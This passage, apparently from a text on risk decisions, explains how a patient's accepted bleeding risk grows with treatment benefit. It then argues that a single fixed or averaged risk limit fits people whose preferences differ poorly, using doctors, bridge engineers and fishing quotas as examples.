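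The answer implies that the risk of bleeding that patient would accept grows with the benefit, as it does when a decision-maker uses harm aversion. Someone with the same preferences should refuse a drug that improves survival by only 1 point if it raises the risk of bleeding by more than 5 points. A fixed limit on bleeding can match these preferences only if the treatments it covers have similar benefits.

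Patients will also disagree about how much risk to accept. If half would accept a 30% risk of bleeding and half only 5%, a limit at the average of 17.5% would suit neither group. A doctor can avoid this by asking each patient, but the engineer of a public bridge and the minister who sets a herring quota have to choose one level of risk for everyone.
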